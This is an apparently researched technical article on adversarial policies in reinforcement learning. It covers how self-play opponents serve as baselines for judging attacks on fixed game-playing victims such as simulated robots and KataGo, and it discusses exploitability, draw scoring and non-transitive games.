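# Self-play agents as baselines for testing adversarial policies in reinforcement learning

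## Self-play, fixed victims and adversarial policies

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained solely to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, which stays fixed while the adversary learns. The adversary learns through reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error at collecting reward. It makes the same legal moves as any other player, so it can influence the victim only through how it plays. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack in contests between simulated robots, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) later used it against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player.

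The victims in this research mostly come from self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, its past versions, or a partner that learns alongside it. Self-play agents also serve as baselines for both attacks and defenses. An attack has to score higher against the victim than an ordinary self-play opponent does, and researchers judge a hardened victim by comparing it with one trained by ordinary self-play. Both comparisons rest on a few ideas from game theory.

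### Policies, games and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state of the game, a probability for each available action. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A two-player Markov game consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. With $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, this is

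$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)).$$

Each player's objective is to maximize its expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$.

Not every test game is zero-sum from the start. Czempin and Gleave (2022) had to alter both of theirs in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which agents shoot light beams at each other, they took a point from the tagged player to match the point the tagger won. The robot contests, which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, are only roughly zero-sum. The winner of a sumo bout got +1000 and the loser −1000, but both sides lost 1000 in a draw.

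In a symmetric game, one policy can play both sides. A chess program swaps the two players' pieces in its board description, and the same network then chooses the other side's move. This does not work when the roles differ. In the robot game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it, so Bansal and colleagues trained two separate policies as a pair.

Bansal and colleagues also found that when agents trained against the most recent version of their opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. So they drew the opponent at random from versions between $\delta v$ and $v$, where $v$ is the current iteration, $\delta = 1$ means only the latest version and $\delta = 0$ means the whole history. When they played the resulting agents against each other in sumo with humanoid bodies, agents trained with $\delta = 0.5$ won 63% of their games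 on average, compared with 35% for $\delta = 0$ and 25% for $\delta = 1$. With four-legged "ant" bodies, $\delta = 0$ did best, winning 50% compared with 34% for $\delta = 1$. They suggest that a humanoid acting at random falls over and provides little useful training, while a random ant on a small arena still offers some opposition. Sampling uniformly from all past versions is called fictitious self-play, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that it produces more robust policies than training against the current version alone.

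The experiments rely mainly on two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which KataGo uses, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, then uses the tree to choose a move. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning.

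### How a fixed victim turns the game into a single-agent problem

During self-play each agent has a moving target, because its partner is part of its environment and the partner keeps changing. The attacker removes this difficulty by freezing the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. One step of the game then runs as follows:

1. The game is in state $s$, and the adversary chooses an action $a_\alpha$.
2. The frozen policy draws the victim's action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$.
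3. The transition function $T$ produces the next state $s'$ from both actions.

For the adversary, the second step is no different from a roll of dice with fixed odds. It can therefore disappear into the rules of the game:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The reward function absorbs the victim's action in the same way and becomes $R'_\alpha$. What remains, $(S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, has only one decision-maker. It is a Markov decision process, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, and the adversary's task is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of

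$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big).$$

An attacker may know the simulator's physics perfectly and still not know the transition function $T_\alpha$, because it also depends on the victim's policy. The attacker therefore has to learn by playing against the victim. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO. The only reward came at the end of each episode, and it was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

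Some of the robot victims have recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, so their actions depend on more than the visible state. The reduction still holds if the state includes that memory, but the adversary has to learn without observing that part of the state.

Applying the same idea to Go requires a change to the search. KataGo normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense in self-play but would give an adversary the wrong model of its victim. Wang and colleagues therefore used the victim's network for the victim's turns in the adversary's search. They also trained the adversary only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

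The attacker's access to the victim is limited, but papers label it differently. Gleave and colleagues allow "black-box" access, meaning that the attacker can observe as many of the victim's actions as it likes but not its weights or internal activations. The "gray-box" attacker of Wang and colleagues can also run the victim's network on any position it chooses, again without reading the weights. Czempin and Gleave use "grey-box" for an attacker that only trains against a fixed victim, which Gleave and colleagues call black-box access. All of these attackers can play or query the victim freely but cannot look inside it, as is the case for anyone with a runnable copy of a program. The fixed victim is also realistic, as Gleave and colleagues argue, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

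### Best response, game value and exploitability

Let $v(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the adversary's expected return when the two policies meet. A best response to the victim is a policy that makes this number as large as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. In a finite two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same expected return, the value of the game:

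$$v^* = \max_{\pi_\alpha} \min_{\pi_\nu} v(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\nu} \max_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

It is the most that the adversary's side can guarantee itself, and also the least that a perfect victim has to concede. Exploitability is what a best response gains beyond it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*.$$

An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, and a positive value means that some opponent could exploit the policy. Definitions differ slightly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) average exploitability over both player positions. The game's value for one position is the negative of its value for the other, so the two cancel and the average can be computed without knowing $v^*$. For an attack on one victim in one role, though,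 the one-sided version is more relevant.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the calculation, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the victim instead plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An adversary that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a game. Always playing rock averages $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, and always playing scissors averages $0.25 - 0.50 = -0.25$. Mixing moves gives a weighted average of these scores, which cannot exceed 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25.

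The equilibrium player's average payoff against this victim is zero, the mean of 0.25, 0 and −0.25. An opponent that is impossible to exploit can still fail to exploit an obvious bias. A self-play partner can therefore score evenly against a victim with a large weakness, and finding that weakness takes an opponent trained to do so.

### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

The definition of exploitability contains a maximum over all possible policies, and training produces just one. For any adversary $\hat\pi_\alpha$ that comes out of training,

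$$v(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^* \;\le\; \text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu).$$

If the attacker in the example stops learning when it plays half rock and half paper, it earns 0.125 a game. This shows that the victim is exploitable by at least 0.125, though the true figure is 0.25. If the attacker gets stuck playing only rock, it earns zero, the same as it would against a perfect victim.

The gap between the bound and the exact value depends on the game and the attacker. In small games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. Timbers and colleagues put the time for Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, at 30 microseconds. The same calculation is infeasible for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states. They also trained an attacker on games where they could compute the exact value for comparison. Using a neural network against a victim that moved at random, the attacker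 achieved 94% of the exact value in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker. In a much larger poker game, against a victim that calls every bet, it achieved only 69%. A search method with a hand-made poker heuristic achieved 99% against the same victim.

Computing the bound also requires a value for $v^*$. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $v^*$ is 0, so an adversary with a positive average return has found a weakness in the victim. In a game with unequal roles, such as You Shall Not Pass, researchers generally do not know $v^*$ and must use the score of the victim's self-play partner instead. The adversary's and the partner's scores are both averages over a finite number of games, so they also have sampling error.

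Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an agent is to beat, so Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs before it wins as well. They compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so they are equally exploitable, even though the first is plainly the better player.

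### Why self-play might give robust agents, and why it might not

There were good reasons to expect victims trained by self-play to resist adversarial policies. Their training is already adversarial, since they play against an opponent that is being trained to beat them. Wang and colleagues note that training image classifiers on hostile inputs is a somewhat effective defence, though it takes a lot of computation. They add that self-play will tend to have found any exploit that is easy to discover, and that the victim will have learned to counter it.

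The theory also looked encouraging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point of self-play, where neither side can gain from further learning. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* describes even plain self-play as provably convergent for games of perfect information such as Go.

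Practical training does not meet the assumptions behind these guarantees. The result for fictitious play applies to the average of a player's strategies over its whole history, whereas the victim in an experiment is usually a single network from late in training. For example, a rock-paper-scissors learner that always answers its own latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Its average play approaches the equilibrium, but at any point in training it makes the same move every time and loses every game to the right reply. Similar cycles can arise wherever strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Heinrich and Silver found that common reinforcement learning methods diverged in Leduc poker, while their own method, which trains a second network to imitate the agent's average past play, approached an equilibrium.

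The learner may also never find a best response. Czempin and Gleave point out that, even in games without cycles, the algorithm can get stuck in a local optimum or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. A pair of agents can then settle into a local equilibrium, where neither can improve through the small changes its algorithm makes, even though a very different policy would win. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work against victims in this state because the adversary starts from random weights, probably far from anything the victim met in training. Bansal and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this problem, in which agents that trained for very long became good against their own partner but did not generalise to opponents from a run with a different random seed.

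Some of this may be due to tuning. Rudolph and colleagues, whose experiments *Reinforcement Learning* summarises, argue that earlier comparisons set PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping behaviour random, far too low for zero-sum games. They recommend values of 0.05 to 2.0, compared with the 0 to 0.01 typical in single-agent training. With that change, PPO and similar methods reached lower exploitability than fictitious play and other game-theoretic methods. The researchers computed exact best responses, so these figures are exact rather than lower bounds. But the games were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with hidden moves. Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus for the robots that later became victims, and results on nine-cell boards don't show whether a bonus would have made those robots harder to exploit.

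## The self-play opponent's score as the threshold for an attack

Researchers usually judge whether an adversary's score is high by having an ordinary self-play opponent play the same victim and comparing the two scores. They need this comparison because nobody can compute an exact best response to a simulated humanoid robot, and a win rate means little by itself. A rate of 60% might be what any competent player reaches in one role but far more than the victim has ever conceded in another.

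Let $\pi_o$ be the self-play opponent and $\hat\pi_\alpha$ the trained adversary, with $v$ again standing for the expected return of the adversary's side. The gain of the attack is

$$G = v(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v(\pi_o, \pi_\nu).$$

The second term is the baseline score. Both terms are measured with the same victim in the same role, so both include any advantage that the rules give the attacking side. The scores can be returns or win rates, as long as both terms use the same measure.

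### Where the threshold comes from

The rules of a symmetric zero-sum game set the threshold at an expected return of zero, which is the value of the game. When the victim plays a copy of itself, both agents have the same expected return, and the two returns sum to zero, so each must be zero. As a win rate, the threshold is 50% if a draw counts as half a win. It is lower if only outright wins count. For example, two identical agents that draw 20% of their games win 40% each. Czempin and Gleave used zero as the threshold in Laser Tag.

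In an asymmetric game, a 50% win rate is not a natural threshold. A blocker that stops the runner in 47% of games may be playing very well or badly, depending on how hard blocking is. The researcher therefore has to measure the threshold by running the self-play opponent against the victim over many games, as Czempin and Gleave did for a pursuit game called Simple Push.

A measured threshold is valid only for the set-up that produced it. In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues found that the ordinary blocker won 47% of its games. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, tested robots from the same public release and got 38%. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the standard error of the difference is about two points. The nine-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and neither paper explains it. Comparing an adversary's score from one paper with a baseline from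 another can therefore overstate or understate the adversary's gain by several points.

### What a positive gain proves

The reasoning from a positive gain to a conclusion about self-play has four steps:

1. In a Nash equilibrium no policy can score higher against the victim than the victim's equilibrium partner does.
2. The adversary sits in the partner's seat, has the partner's legal moves and faces the same frozen victim. An equilibrium partner would therefore score at least as well as the adversary.
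3. The adversary scores higher than the partner, by more than sampling error can explain.
4. The partner is therefore not a best response, and the pair is not in equilibrium.

In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) chose to attack self-play victims because self-play is a popular way to approximate an equilibrium.

Gleave and colleagues argue that the result is surprising, even though an agent that practises only against one fixed opponent could be expected to beat it. Self-play had trained these victims specifically to minimise exploitability, they say, and developers use the same kind of training for programs that compete directly against humans. If the training had succeeded, no amount of practice against a victim would have raised an adversary's score above the partner's.

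However, a score above the threshold shows a weakness somewhere in the pair, possibly only in the victim's training partner. Suppose the value of You Shall Not Pass is 55% for the blocker, the runner plays perfectly, and the blocker it trained with scores only 47%. A well-trained adversary can then reach 55%, a gain of eight points, even though the runner has no weakness. This cannot happen in a symmetric zero-sum game when the baseline opponent is a copy of the victim, because the baseline score then equals the game's value and any positive gain comes from a weakness in the victim.

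A gain of zero or less does not show whether the victim is exploitable. If the partner of the rock-heavy rock-paper-scissors player always plays paper, it earns the maximum of 0.25 a game. The attacker that gets stuck at 0.125 has a gain of −0.125, even though the victim is exploitable.

If the gain is negative, the adversary is not a best response. The adversary could in principle have adopted the partner's policy, so a best response scores at least as much as the partner. An adversary ten points below the baseline is therefore at least ten points below a best response, and its training has missed something that an ordinary opponent already does.

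### How the gain relates to exploitability

The lower bound on exploitability uses the same adversary score as the gain but subtracts the game's value instead of the baseline:

$$\underbrace{v(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*}_{\text{lower bound}} = G + \big[v(\pi_o, \pi_\nu) - v^*\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the amount by which the self-play opponent's score already exceeds the value of the game. It is zero when the victim plays a copy of itself in a symmetric game. In other cases it can be positive or negative, and in an asymmetric game it is usually unknown.

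In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained won 86% of its games, a gain of 39 points over the ordinary blocker's 47%. The game's value is the percentage of games a perfect blocker would win against a perfect runner. If the value is 40%, the ordinary blocker was already winning seven points more than that, and the victim is exploitable by at least 46 points. If the value is 55%, the ordinary blocker was falling eight points short, and the lower bound drops to 31 points, although the gain is still 39. The bound would disappear only if the value were 86% or more, which is unlikely, since the adversary lies on the ground and never touches the runner.

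A researcher can remove the unknown value by attacking both members of the pair. Let $\hat\pi_\beta$ be a second adversary, trained as a runner against the ordinary blocker. Adding the two gains gives

$$\big[v(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v(\pi_o, \pi_\nu)\big] + \big[v(\pi_o, \pi_\nu) - v(\pi_o, \hat\pi_\beta)\big] = v(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v(\pi_o, \hat\pi_\beta).$$

The sum no longer contains the baseline or the value of the game, and it is a lower bound on the two agents' combined exploitability. For instance, if the new runner held the ordinary blocker to 30%, the gains would be 39 and 17 points, and the combined exploitability would be at least 56 points, whatever the value of the game. The sum does not show how much of the 56 points belongs to each agent.

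### The original experiment with robot victims

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from the robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released. Each robot had trained through self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The experiment covered four games and left out a fifth, Run to Goal, because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in its win condition.

| Game | How a side wins | Pre-trained agents | Adversary's result |
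|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | The kicker scores; otherwise the goalie wins if it has stayed near the goal | 3 pairs | Above the baseline against most victims |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner reaches the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins | 1 pair | 86%, baseline 47% |
| Sumo Humans | A robot stays standing after the other has fallen | 3 | 88% against victim 1; 62% and 45% against victims 2 and 3, both below the baseline |
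| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 | At most 12% |

Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. Gleave stresses that it otherwise trained much like an ordinary self-play opponent, with the same algorithm and the same reward at the end of the game, although Bansal and colleagues had also rewarded their robots for intermediate progress early in training. The comparison is informative because the main difference was the opponent the agent practised against. For every victim, the team trained five adversaries from different random seeds and kept the best. They then ran 1,000 games for each pairing and used the highest win rate of any pre-trained opponent against that victim as the baseline score. As controls, they also ran a robot that moved at random and one that did not move, to test whether any strange opponent could beat the victim.

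To tune the attack, the team tried 100 random combinations of training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. They settled on 20 million training steps because longer training improved the results little. With the settings fixed, training an adversary against one victim took about eight hours on four processor cores.

You Shall Not Pass gave the clearest result. With 1,000 games on each side, the standard error of the 39-point gain is about two points, so the adversary certainly did better than the ordinary blocker in that set-up. The size of the gain is less certain. The adversary was the best of five, but only one trained pair existed for this game, so the "best pre-trained opponent" was the victim's own partner. When Bui and colleagues ran the same attack, it won 56% of games and their baseline won 38%, a gain of 18 points. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive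 Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the runner won 60% of its games against a regular blocker and 48% against this kind of adversary. The game has no draws, so the adversary's gain over the regular blocker is 12 points. The 60% comes from only 100 games, which gives it a standard error of five points. All three papers find a positive gain, but the gains in the two later papers are less than half the original. Selecting the best of five adversaries may account for part of the difference.

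Sumo Humans is more instructive because the self-play baseline changes whether the attack counts as a success. A robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary cannot win from the floor as it does in the other humanoid games. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring, and in 88% of games victim 1 fell over while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% of games against victim 2 and 45% against victim 3, but at least one ordinary pre-trained robot beat each of these victims more often.

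The adversary's 62% against victim 2 is below the self-play baseline, because a robot that had never trained specifically to beat victim 2 won more often against it and so demonstrates a larger weakness. The attack added nothing to what a round of ordinary matches would have revealed. Without the baseline, 62% would look like a success, since the adversary wins well over half its games in a symmetric contest after less than 3% of its victim's training. The score does show that the victim is exploitable, as it is at least 12 points above the game's value of 50%. But the adversary fell short of a best response, and this was one of the two games that the team had used for tuning. The 45% against victim 3 is harder to interpret, even in comparison with 50%, because we would need to know how many of the remaining games were draws.

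In Sumo Ants the adversary never won more than 12% of games. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because it controls less of the victim's input. Its joint positions make up 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans, so it has less room to confuse the victim. This fits their results, but ants and humanoids also differ in other ways, including how easily they fall. Draws also complicate the result, because the adversary's reward treated a draw as a loss.

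### How draws can reverse the result

Guo and colleagues argue that the original attack assumes that whatever helps one player hurts the other equally, and that many games violate this assumption. Rewards for intermediate progress can break it, and so can draws that punish both sides. They therefore trained their adversary to maximise its own reward minus the victim's. Under the sumo rewards of Bansal and colleagues, this difference is +2000 for a win, −2000 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so an adversary that cannot win has a good reason to force a draw.

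In Sumo Ants, the adversary jumped to the ground and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. The rules declare a draw if a robot falls from the arena without having touched its opponent. Guo and colleagues regard this as exploiting an unfair rule.

Bui and colleagues then compared both attacks with a regular opponent and with their own attack, which trains a second network to predict the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. The table gives the percentage of games won and, after the slash, the percentage won or drawn. The last column shows the enhanced version of their attack.

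| Game | Regular opponent | Attack of Gleave and colleagues | Attack of Guo and colleagues | Attack of Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 / 29 | 48 / 49 | 80 / 80 | 89 / 90 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 / 38 | 56 / 56 | 68 / 68 | 67 / 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 / 7 | 22 / 61 | 36 / 77 | 72 / 87 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 / 56 | 10 / 41 | 2 / 81 | 3 / 80 |

How draws are scored hardly matters in the two games without many of them, but in Sumo Ants it determines whether the attack outscores the regular opponent. The attack of Guo and colleagues won only 2% of its games, against 39% for the regular opponent, a gain of −37 points. If a draw counts as a success, the scores are 81% and 56%, a gain of +25. If a draw counts as half a win, so that the two players' scores add up to 100%, the adversary scores 41.5% and the regular opponent 47.5%, a gain of −6. Only this last scoring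 matches the zero-sum definition of exploitability. By that standard, none of the three attacks showed any weakness in the ant, since all of them scored below 50%. An agent that could force a draw every time would score exactly 50%, the value of the game, so it would keep the victim from winning without exploiting it in the game-theoretic sense.

Sumo Humans has the opposite problem to victim 2. The regular opponent won only 7%, which sets a very low threshold. With draws counted as half, the original attack scored 41.5%, a gain of more than 34 points. But the game is symmetric, so its value is 50%, and the attack scored below that. The large gain reflects a weak reference opponent and is not evidence that the victim is exploitable. The attack of Guo and colleagues reached 56.5% and that of Bui and colleagues 79.5%, so both exceeded 50% as well as the baseline. In symmetric games it makes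 sense to apply both tests, because comparing the score with 50% shows whether the victim has a weakness, and comparing it with the baseline shows whether the attack found more than an ordinary opponent does.

The rules for a draw also differ between papers. Bansal and colleagues scored a sumo bout as a draw if a robot fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues gave the win to the robot still standing, because they wanted to allow attacks that work without contact. This difference in scoring may help explain why Gleave and colleagues' attack won between 45% and 88% of humanoid sumo games in their own tests, but won only 22% and drew 39% when Bui and colleagues ran it.

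### Choosing the reference opponent

The natural threshold is the score of the victim's own training partner, because the equilibrium argument is about that pair. This score also accounts for any advantage built into the opponent's role. But the victim has had hundreds of millions of steps to adapt to this partner, so the partner's score may be unusually low, and an adversary might beat it merely by being unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues argue that their victims do not have this problem, since those victims beat a range of opponents.

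Opponents from independent self-play runs control for unfamiliarity, because the victim has never played them and nobody trained them to beat it. Using the best of them, as Gleave and colleagues did, sets a higher threshold. Suppose the victim's own self-play partner wins 41% of games against it, and two independent opponents win 49% and 63%. An adversary that wins 60% is 19 points above the partner and nine above the average of the three, but three below the best. An adversary that wins 70% would pass whichever of these thresholds was used.

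The threshold also rises with the number of candidate opponents. Gleave and colleagues had four pre-trained agents for Sumo Ants, three for Sumo Humans, three pairs for Kick and Defend and only one pair for You Shall Not Pass, so beating the best pre-trained opponent is a stricter test in some games than in others. Sampling error raises the threshold slightly. If four opponents all have a true win rate of 50%, the highest of their measured rates over 1,000 games each will average about 51.6%. Real differences between training runs can raise it much more. Keeping the best of five adversaries raises the attack's score in the same way. This is reasonable for showing that a weakness exists, since one successful adversary is enough, but it overestimates what a typical attack achieves.

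Czempin and Gleave trained some victims against populations of two to 16 opponents, and counted an attack as successful if it scored higher against the victim than those opponents did on average at the end of training. Averaging evens out the luck of a single opponent and reflects what the victim faced in training. They calculated a separate threshold for each population size because different populations could settle at different scores, although in practice the scores differed by less than 3%. If an adversary scores above the average, the population as a whole was not a best response to the victim, but one of its members may still do as well as the adversary.

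Guo and colleagues, by contrast, used the earlier attack as their main baseline. This shows which attack is stronger, but not whether either beats ordinary play. In the video game StarCraft II, their adversary won 98% of its games and the earlier attack won 31%. A separate table in the paper reports that the victim lost 53% of its games to a regular opponent. The new attack therefore gained 45 percentage points over the regular opponent, while the earlier one did worse than that opponent. In Kick and Defend, the victim lost 86% of its games to the regular opponent and 86% to the new adversary. If both tables describe the same victim, the new attack gained nothing over the regular opponent, even though it far outperformed the earlier attack, which won 55%. Bui and colleagues measured only 28% for the regular opponent in this game, so the result depends heavily on which robots take part.

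None of these baselines controls for the advantage of training against a fixed opponent. The self-play opponents had 34 to 68 times as much training as the original robot adversaries, so total experience cannot explain the adversaries' success. But an adversary trains only against the exact policy it will face in the test, while a self-play agent trains against a series of older and changing policies. Czempin and Gleave compared the adversary and the baseline after 25 million steps each, which equalises the amount of training but not this difference in training opponents.

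A stricter control would freeze the victim and train its self-play partner against it for the same 20 million steps as the adversary. If the partner's score also rose from 47% to 86%, training against a fixed victim would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 47%, the adversary's start from random weights would be the likelier explanation. Gleave and colleagues used only a random robot, a motionless one and the pre-trained opponents as released for their baselines, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

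## Whether the adversary exploits a weakness or simply plays better

A score above the baseline does not show how the adversary earned it. A policy that plays the whole game better than the victim would also beat the self-play opponent's score. In Go such a policy is easy to produce, because a copy of KataGo that trains for longer than the victim, or searches deeper on each move, will win most of their games. Wang and colleagues call this a degenerate attack. To exclude it, they look for a third player that completes a cycle:

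1. The adversary beats the victim.
2. The victim beats the third player.
3. The third player beats the adversary.

A generally stronger adversary would beat the third player too, and so fail the last step. Small cycles are common among players of similar strength, since one style of play may counter another. The test is therefore most convincing when the victim is far stronger than the third player. Wang and colleagues used human amateurs, who have no realistic chance against KataGo but beat the adversaries trained against it.

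They also report how much computation the adversary used for training and for choosing each move (inference), beside its win rate. Without these figures, a reader cannot distinguish an exploit that wins 97% of games with little computation from a program that wins 97% because it had ten times the victim's computing power. Low computation alone doesn't prove that the adversary exploits a weakness, though. Somebody might find a more efficient training method and produce a better Go player than KataGo in a fraction of the time, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack.

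### Transitive and non-transitive games

The test works because a cycle cannot occur if a single number describes each player's strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write $\phi(v, w)$ for the advantage of agent $v$ over agent $w$, so that $\phi(w, v) = -\phi(v, w)$. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ such that

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

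Adding up the advantages around any loop of three players then gives zero:

$$[f(a) - f(b)] + [f(b) - f(c)] + [f(c) - f(a)] = 0.$$

If each player beat the next in a loop, all three terms would be positive and could not sum to zero. A game with such a loop is non-transitive.

By this definition, the highest-rated agent in a transitive game does best against every opponent. An adversary trained against one fixed victim could therefore improve only by becoming a better player in general, and no policy could beat the victim while losing to everyone else.

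Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use, fit this scheme if we measure the advantage in log odds. The log odds of a win probability $P$ are $\ln[P/(1-P)]$, which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Under the Elo model, the log odds that one player beats another are proportional to the difference between their ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if each agent's advantages and disadvantages average to zero over all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. They prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the same split for a finite table of results between agents. Most real games therefore contain some cycles, and their size among the players in question is what matters for an attack.

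A researcher may also miss a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. Similarly, an adversary that beats the victim and every third player tried may lose to one that nobody has tried.

### Whether skilled play becomes transitive

Balduzzi and colleagues say that self-play assumes transitivity because it treats a win over the latest version as progress against all earlier ones. They acknowledge that self-play has worked well in chess and Go, but say that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft. They recommend training against populations of varied agents, since a non-transitive game may have no single best agent to aim for.

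In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and wide at modest levels of skill, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards perfect play, where the result depends mostly on skill. They observed this shape when they analysed nine games.

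They also prove that the wide part can be enormous. The proof relies on players sending each other messages through their moves. A game is $n$-bit communicative if each player can transmit $n$ bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. Strategies can use these early moves to identify themselves, and each pair can then play to a result chosen in advance. With $n$ bits, any table of wins and losses between $2^n$ strategies can therefore be produced by some set of strategies, including a table that forms one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. In Go, the players can signal on half of the board, which gives at least 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

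The strategies in these cycles are weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues think a human player is unlikely to use them. Consistent with this, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycling at middling Elo ratings, and much less among the strongest players, in games from the website Lichess. But human players try to play well against everyone. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a training algorithm may instead find a very weak strategy that happens to meet its goal, and cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Adversarial training is prone to this because its only goal is to beat one opponent.

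Wang and colleagues take the spinning-top hypothesis to imply that comparisons involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and report that their adversaries contradict it. The contradiction depends on whether KataGo is in the narrow upper part of the spinning top, where the hypothesis allows few cycles. In a simplified version of the hypothesis, Czarnecki and colleagues divide strategies into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice and the novice beats the adversary, all three must share a layer. KataGo would then still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where cycles are common, despite its superhuman rating against ordinary opponents. The hypothesis could still hold for strategies close to perfect play, but a high Elo rating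 would not be enough to identify them.

### A rating calculation for You Shall Not Pass

The three-player test needs some adjustment for You Shall Not Pass, because the adversary and the normal opponent are both blockers and cannot play each other. Gleave and colleagues instead tested both blockers against two versions of the same runner, the ordinary victim and a masked victim. The masked victim had the same skills, but its input always gave the blocker's position as a fixed value typical of the start of a game, so it could not see what the blocker was doing.

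Suppose each robot had a single rating. The log odds of a win for the blocker would then be

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = f(\text{blocker}) - f(\text{runner}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the advantage that the rules give to the blocker's role. Subtracting the normal blocker's log odds from the adversary's, with the same runner in both cases, removes both the runner's rating and $c$. Only $f(\text{adversary}) - f(\text{normal blocker})$ remains. The gap should therefore be the same against both runners.

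| Blocker | Wins against sighted runner | Log odds | Wins against masked runner | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | −0.12 | 78% | 1.27 |
| Adversary | 86% | 1.82 | about 1% | −4.60 |
| Gap (adversary minus normal) | | +1.94 | | −5.86 |

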